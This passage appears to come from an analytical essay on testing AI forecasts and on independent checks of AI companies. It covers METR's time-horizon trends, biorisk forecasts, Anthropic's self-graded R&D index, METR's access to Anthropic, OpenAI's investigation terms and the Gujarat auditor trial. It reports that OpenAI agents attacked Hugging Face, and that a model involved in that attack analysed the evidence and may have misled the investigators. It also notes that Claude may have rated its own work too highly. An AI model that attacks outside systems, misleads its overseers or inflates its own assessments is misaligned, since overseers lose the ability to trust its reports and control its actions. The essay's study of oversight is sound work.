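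Kacper Saks, an engineer who builds trading systems, argues in his self-published book *The Validation Crisis* (2026) that forecasters fit a curve to one period and extend it without testing it on data they had set aside. METR reran its measurements on a larger set of tasks and found much the same doubling time, but Saks points out that this checks the measurement and not the forecast. He recommends making the forecast from what people knew at an earlier date and scoring it against what followed.

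METR's figures allow a rough test of the long-term trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes, and the long-term doubling time was then about seven months. Extending that trend would have predicted about two and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. METR's January table gives 320 minutes, more than five hours. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20 percent, but the result would still be more than four hours. The long-term trend failed this test, though two models are thin evidence. The faster trend hasn't passed a similar test, because it was calculated from the very models one would want to predict.

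Saks also predicted that his own method would widen the error range of one well-known projection at least 2.3 times. It widened the range 1.285 times, and he reported the failure. His method requires the number of model versions a forecaster tried before publishing one, which forecasters rarely disclose. An outside checker could ask them to record it.

METR's longer forecasts now have a more basic problem, because METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. It put the Mythos preview at 16 hours or more. Starting from 16 hours, the three trends predict horizons of about 76, 46 and 32 hours after 200 days. These predictions are far enough apart that METR could tell within seven months which trend was right, if it had enough tasks of that length. Writing such tasks is slow, because somebody has to find out how long each one takes a skilled person.

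The 80 percent horizon is still short enough to measure. The median expert on LEAP expects it to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Growing from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, so the horizon would get there in early 2027 even if each doubling took 197 days. The 80 percent horizon may not grow at the same rate as the 50 percent one, but the panellists seem to expect a marked slowdown, and it will soon be possible to check their forecasts.

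### Forecasts of biological harm

A test score doesn't measure what people can do with a model. Respondents to the 2025 survey gave a median 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high that year. OpenAI did, and Epoch AI concluded that forecasters had underestimated how much the models would help non-experts. But the outcome depended on OpenAI's own classification, and a company can raise a rating as a precaution without showing that its models have made any novice more dangerous.

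In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants didn't expect a model to do this before about 2030. Further testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done it in 2025.

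The result counts against the specialists' capability forecast. It doesn't test their harm forecast, but it makes that forecast harder to interpret. Specialists who thought the score was years away may have pictured a much more useful model than o3, and so overestimated the danger from a model that merely gets the score. They might equally have underestimated the danger, if they underrated what models can do in a laboratory as much as they underrated how models would do on the test.

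Waiting to see whether such an epidemic occurs won't help much in testing the estimate. If the true risk is 1.5 percent a year, the chance of going 200 years without one is about 5 percent (0.985^200). A legislature would therefore have to wait about 200 years without such an epidemic before it could reject the estimate with the usual 95 percent confidence, and AI would change in that time.

The study also includes one of the few published estimates of what safeguards would achieve. The median specialist thought that mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, together with stronger protections on AI models, would cut the yearly risk from 1.5 to 0.4 percent. This reduction of nearly three-quarters is a value for r, the share of the risk that a rule removes, in the earlier formula for the action threshold. Nobody has tested the estimate, and no single frontier AI rule contains both measures.

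A randomised trial can test something closer to real use. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that resemble parts of the work of producing a virus. Half could use AI models and half only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core series. People with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In cell culture, for instance, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

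This trial is better evidence about present capability than any exam score, because it measures people doing the work. It suggests that mid-2025 models didn't turn many novices into competent virologists. But the trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. The researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. An official who reported that AI had no effect would be making the sort of hidden choice Douglas found in the dioxin studies.

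The trial also doesn't test a capability forecast, because the models released since then are considerably better. The harm forecast also depends on whether anyone wants to make a weapon and can get the materials, which the trial leaves out. Nor can the trial show whether a law would help, although a second trial could at least test one step in the causal forecast by comparing novices using a model with safeguards to novices using the same model without them.

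### Can anyone detect exaggerated fears of extinction?

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter saying 12 percent or more and a quarter saying 0.25 percent or less.

The outcome can't settle this dispute. Both groups considered it likely that people would survive to 2100, so survival wouldn't show which group was right, and if people die out, no one will be left to check the forecasts. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers in *AI going rogue?* and concluded that people can neither prove nor disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. They also found many bold claims with little support. That is a good reason to examine the assumptions behind a forecast,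 which is possible now.

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is hopeless to judge forecasters by their records on other rare events, because they believe a habit of overestimating such events is "simply empirically undetectable". They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that she never goes below 1 percent, even for a one in a million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. They say it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, for F to have a 95 percent chance of a better average score than G.

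In their example, F and G forecast different events, so most of the difference between the two average scores is luck, since one of them may have had harder questions. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. F and G would then give identical forecasts, and get identical scores, for every event with a true probability above 1 percent, so that luck would cancel out and their scores would differ only on the rare events.

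The following calculation is not Narayanan and Kapoor's, though it keeps their other assumptions. Let e be G's minimum forecast, here 0.01. With the logarithmic score, F's average advantage per shared question is about e²/4, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about e²/4. For F to lead with 95 percent probability, the average advantage over N questions has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero. This gives

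N = 1.645² × (e²/4) ÷ (e²/4)² ≈ 10.8/e² ≈ 108,000.

If the organisers ask only about events with true probabilities below 1 percent, spread evenly over that range, the advantage and the variance both rise to about e/4. N then falls to about 10.8/e, or 1,100. The same method works for the Brier score.

| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
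| Shared, with any true probability | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| Shared, with every true probability below 1% | about 1,100 | about 810 |

These figures are rough. Only five or six of the 1,100 events would happen, so luck would still matter. Real forecasters don't know the true probabilities, and organisers can't be sure which events belong in the last row. But ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, releases 1,000 questions every two weeks, so a thousand questions is a practical number. At that rate, even 108,000 would take only about four years.

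A cruder check needs even fewer forecasts. Suppose G gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. If her forecasts were right, the chance that none of the events would happen is about 5 percent (0.99^300). If none happens, that is fairly good evidence that she exaggerates the chances.

A checker can detect a habit of exaggerating small chances, given enough comparable events, but there are none for extinction from AI. An organiser could ask about rarer accidents and attacks involving AI, but the answers to 300 such questions wouldn't be independent, because one unexpectedly capable model could change many of them. Someone who exaggerates the chance of a model being stolen also might not exaggerate the chance of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about the lack of a reference class therefore still holds, although their statistical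 argument proves much less than they claim.

Another tournament might not add independent evidence either. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's long-run forecasts, and that the published medians now give everyone an obvious starting point. If the next group's estimates cluster more tightly, that may be because the forecasters learned something or because they started from the published medians.

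### How soon a check can come

Forecasts of a rule's effects have been tested least. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found that an earlier generation of AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study causal forecasts. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which is impossible with a real country. The experiments may show whether a forecaster can distinguish cause from coincidence, but not whether the forecaster understands how AI companies respond to a law.

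The table compares the main kinds of forecast by when each could be checked against the outcome and how useful that check would be. A reviewer can examine any forecast's method and assumptions right away if the forecaster discloses them.

| Forecast | When the outcome can provide a check | How good the check is |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do now | Days for a written test, months for a laboratory trial | Good for scores; weaker for real use, because trials are small and models change |
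| A test score next year | One to two years | Good, if the question fixes the test and the conditions |
| Company revenue | About a year | Good, if the companies' figures are reliable |
| Time horizons well above 16 hours | When someone has built enough long tasks | Poor at present |
| The arrival of AGI | Years or decades | Poor, because people disagree about the definition |
| How much a model helps novices with dangerous work | Months for each generation of models | Fair, with large trials and harmless substitutes |
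| The yearly risk of a human-caused pandemic | Centuries, if no pandemic occurs | Very poor |
| How much of a risk a law removes | Years for common incidents; perhaps never for catastrophes | Fair where officials can compare similar companies with and without the rule; otherwise very poor |
| Human extinction from AI | Never in time to be useful | None |

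## Can a checker have both access and independence?

When a forecast's outcome will be known too late to help, a checker has to examine the forecast's data and method instead. Most of the useful data on upcoming AI systems is inside a few companies. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that evidence on how far AI is automating AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by those companies. A company that opens its records can choose whom to admit and whether to invite them back. A checker who hopes to return therefore has a reason to be agreeable, even if she is unpaid.

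A checker who stays outside a company keeps her independence but may be badly wrong. In November 2026, after months inside Anthropic, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. They are among the best-informed outsiders in the field, but much of the evidence came from unreleased Anthropic models that they couldn't have tested from outside.

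### Companies measuring themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without any human. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

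Anthropic sampled its internal records from July, including staff messages, and listed about 15,000 tasks, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sorted these into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then researched how staff did each kind of task and how much of it AI did, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of AI involvement.

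Anthropic concedes that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that no standard method exists, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The 26 percent figure depends heavily on where Claude, as the grader, draws the line between AL3 and AL4. Claude graded more than 90 percent of the work AL3 or above, so about 64 percent was graded AL3. If it had wrongly promoted a tenth of the AL3 work to AL4, the true shares would be about 19 percent at AL4 and 71 percent at AL3 (19 + 0.1 × 71 ≈ 26). The steep rise since February may also overstate how much the models improved, because a modest improvement could move many tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once.

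Anthropic says any developer could reproduce the index with its own data and have a third party validate it (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). To repeat Anthropic's own measurement, an outsider would need the sampled records, the rules for grouping them, the instructions to both copies of Claude, and the weight of each category in the total. The outsider could then have people grade a random hundred of the 378 specific categories without showing them Claude's answers. That isn't a huge job, but Anthropic would have to let outsiders read its employees' messages.

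People already base forecasts on the index. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. If Claude rates itself too highly, Todd's dates are too early.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) made a similar claim, announcing that the company had built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its evidence includes how long AI agents run, how much researchers spend on them, and how many experiments each researcher conducts. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labour. These figures measure effort better than they measure research, because an agent's work on a bad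 idea also adds to the total.

The success rates are more informative. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long they would take a person and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the rates considerably. If agents clearly succeed at 60 tasks out of 100, clearly fail at 20 and have uncertain outcomes on the other 20, this method gives a success rate of 75 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent.

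OpenAI's definition of a research intern doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, which are much shorter than a few days. A sceptic could accept all of OpenAI's data and still deny that it has an intern. To check the success rates, she would need a random sample of sessions, including the uncertain ones, and researchers able to judge the results. OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Unless it publishes these criteria for that goal first, it will again decide for itself whether it has succeeded.

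### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence on this subject before. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of 16 staff, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research well before it could fully automate it.

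METR examined Anthropic again from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This time Anthropic showed it test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training methods, internal surveys, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR also interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

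METR estimated that the models' scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had doubled, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Some of the apparent speed-up may be due to unusually slow progress from 2023 to 2025. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, on which models may have improved more than on other tasks.

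Access also let METR discount some of the more dramatic evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and individual productivity isn't the same as the whole company's. An outsider who had heard only that figure could have made a very inaccurate forecast.

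METR also compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report understated how fast development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is a strong argument for inside access, because someone who read only the public report could not have discovered the understatement.

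The public, however, can see little of METR's evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found especially informative. METR could still disclose what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether its findings depended on that material. METR admits that readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

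Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious reason, because an audit meant to reduce a danger shouldn't spread it. But Anthropic itself decided what to redact, in a report that criticised its public statements. The redacted forecast fails even Badano and Bonotti's lenient test for a public reason, because no outsider can check it.

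It's unclear which findings Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress that would worry a regulator. Readers therefore can't assume that the hidden evidence is either more or less alarming than the published conclusion.

The forecasts of a future model's results may be the most useful thing METR saw. Once that model exists, METR could compare the forecasts with the model's actual scores, and after doing this for several models it would have a record of how accurate Anthropic's forecasts are. Anthropic would have to give METR access again for these comparisons.

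### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three outsiders, two METR staff members and Greenblatt, study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, although related behaviour had begun in training in May and OpenAI's systems remained compromised after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, including one OpenAI requested on whether the test's design had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. A forecaster would most want answers to those excluded questions,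 because they bear on whether the next model will do something similar.

METR had earlier listed what a full investigation should cover, including causes in training and the developer's countermeasures, and said it could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned two but invited them back twice when the data proved incomplete. The investigators substantially revised their account each time, so their account would have been much poorer after only two days.

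They worked from about 1.2 million entries the agents had left on a shared message board and roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for whatever they wanted to see.

OpenAI had picked the first roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which could have left out important activity. It later supplied almost 1,200 chosen by a much simpler search. To test how complete the collection was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This is a clever way to check whether a company has been selective, but it is limited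 here because OpenAI also supplied the messages.

Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they had AI agents analyse most of it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The researchers found several errors in the model's work and said they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A model from another company would have been more independent, though OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

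The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits to run the model. METR's general policy is to refuse compensation for risk assessments while accepting access to models and free use of them from the companies. That is much better than taking a fee, but a company can still decide how thorough an investigation will be by deciding how much computing to give away.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions, which makes their account easier to assess than METR's on Anthropic. OpenAI also published its own report, which the investigators hadn't seen beforehand and didn't verify.

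A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American air crash. The Board can subpoena evidence. Manufacturers help it establish technical facts, but they don't write its conclusions, and it doesn't need their permission to publish. A similar body for AI would solve much of the problem for incidents, though it would start work only after one had happened.

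### When an independent test is wrong

A checker could use public tests to try to avoid depending on companies, but outsiders' tests have faults too, and companies sometimes pay for them.

OpenAI found faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified, the software test that *AI 2027* used. Professional software developers had missed these faults when they screened the problems before OpenAI released this version of the test in 2024. OpenAI's later audit examined only problems that models often failed. Those problems are a sensible place to look for checks that reject good answers, but the audit would tend to miss checks that accept bad ones, because models would usually pass them. OpenAI's own models had been scored on the test, so it had more reason to look for checks that reject good answers.

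In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, its mathematics test, that dealt with errors in 42 percent of the problems. Not every error changes a model's score, but the correction makes old results harder to interpret. In the survey about the end of 2025, for instance, the median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but the outcome was measured on the uncorrected problems. Someone would have to retest the 2025 models on the new version to learn whether the forecast was that accurate.

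FrontierMath also had an undisclosed sponsor, OpenAI, when Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024. The funding became public in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding either. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open with contributors.

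The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it. OpenAI got its higher score with an earlier version of the model and more computing power, so the difference isn't evidence of cheating. But people had reason to wonder, because the sponsorship had been secret and OpenAI had the solutions. Epoch AI could have avoided most of the suspicion by naming OpenAI as the sponsor on the first day and withholding a set of solutions from it.

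The temptation to take such money will recur. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that models now take only months to master tests whose designers expected them to stay hard for years. Someone has to keep paying experts to write new tests, and AI companies have both the money and an interest in the results.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from environmental audits of factories in Gujarat, India. The state requires yearly audits of factories with a high potential to pollute, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

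Researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Nothing changed for one group. In the other, the regulator assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Independent technicians then revisited a random sample of these factories to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solids such as soot). Repeat measurements showed that the true figure was about 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The new system also led factories to cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

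Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. Choosing honest auditors, or telling them to be independent, would therefore have been a poor substitute for changing who hired and paid them. The same is probably true for AI. California bars auditors from having certain financial interests in the companies they audit, but it lets those companies choose and pay them.

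The Gujarat trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Nobody knows whether the auditors would have become honest if a central fund had paid them while the factories kept choosing them. METR's position is similar, because it refuses fees but Anthropic and OpenAI still decided whether to invite it.

The repeat measurements will be the hardest part to copy. A technician can remeasure a factory's chimney a few weeks after the auditor. An AI regulator could similarly recheck a test score, the grades in Anthropic's index or OpenAI's judgements of whether an agent succeeded, but it can't remeasure a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in 2028. It could ask a second reviewer to examine the same evidence, but paying the first reviewer to agree with the second would reward conventional opinions. Agreement also wouldn't show that the reviewers were right. The two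 teams that forecast COVID-19 deaths agreed closely, and both forecasts were far too low.

Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and enough auditors to make random assignment meaningful, but there are only a handful of frontier AI companies and few groups that could audit them. Nearly all the factories wanted low pollution readings, so researchers knew which way a dishonest auditor would err. An AI company may want investors to think its models are powerful and regulators to think they are harmless, so a biased audit could err in either direction.

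### Comparing the checkers

Government institutes have mostly depended on companies' consent for access. The American institute had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it and its British counterpart jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Private groups have sometimes had extensive access on the same basis. By June 2026, METR had used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

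| | Public bodies | Private verifiers | Scored forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Taxes or contributions from governments | Usually fees from the companies they check; donations in METR's case | Grants, prizes, clients or trading profits |
| Access | Mostly voluntary; the European Commission can demand it | Potentially deep, on terms the company negotiates | Usually public information only |
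| Ability to publish | Free to give opinions, but not to reveal trade secrets; politicians may interfere | The company may redact the report or keep it private | Almost complete |
| Penalty for error | Criticism, a smaller budget or a changed mandate | Loss of reputation, clients or registration | A worse score and less prize money, once the question resolves |

Private verifiers face the most worrying penalty, because a company can stop inviting them for being right about something embarrassing as well as for making a mistake. Forecasters face the fairest penalty, because their scores depend only on what happened, but it doesn't apply to the distant or catastrophic events that matter most. Public bodies can outlast a company's displeasure, but they may face little penalty for a bad forecast unless somebody tracks their accuracy.

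Abaluck's evaluator models would avoid some of these problems, since they could read a company's files without having a future contract at stake. But regulators would keep the models' explanations sealed, so the public would be in much the same position as readers of METR's redacted report.

A government could instead divide the work between reviewers and forecasters. METR's full report on Anthropic already exists, and thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A few reviewers whom Anthropic hadn't chosen could read the 100 pages in private and publish a short judgement on whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions. Forecasters with good records could then use both documents to estimate how fast capabilities will grow, and the public could score their estimates. The reviewers might leak, and a congressional committee might choose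 them for their politics, but readers would no longer have to rely on METR's word alone.

Anthropic plans to admit embedded evaluators from several organizations, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. If each group rechecked a random sample of another's findings, the checks would be similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, though Anthropic would still have chosen all the groups.
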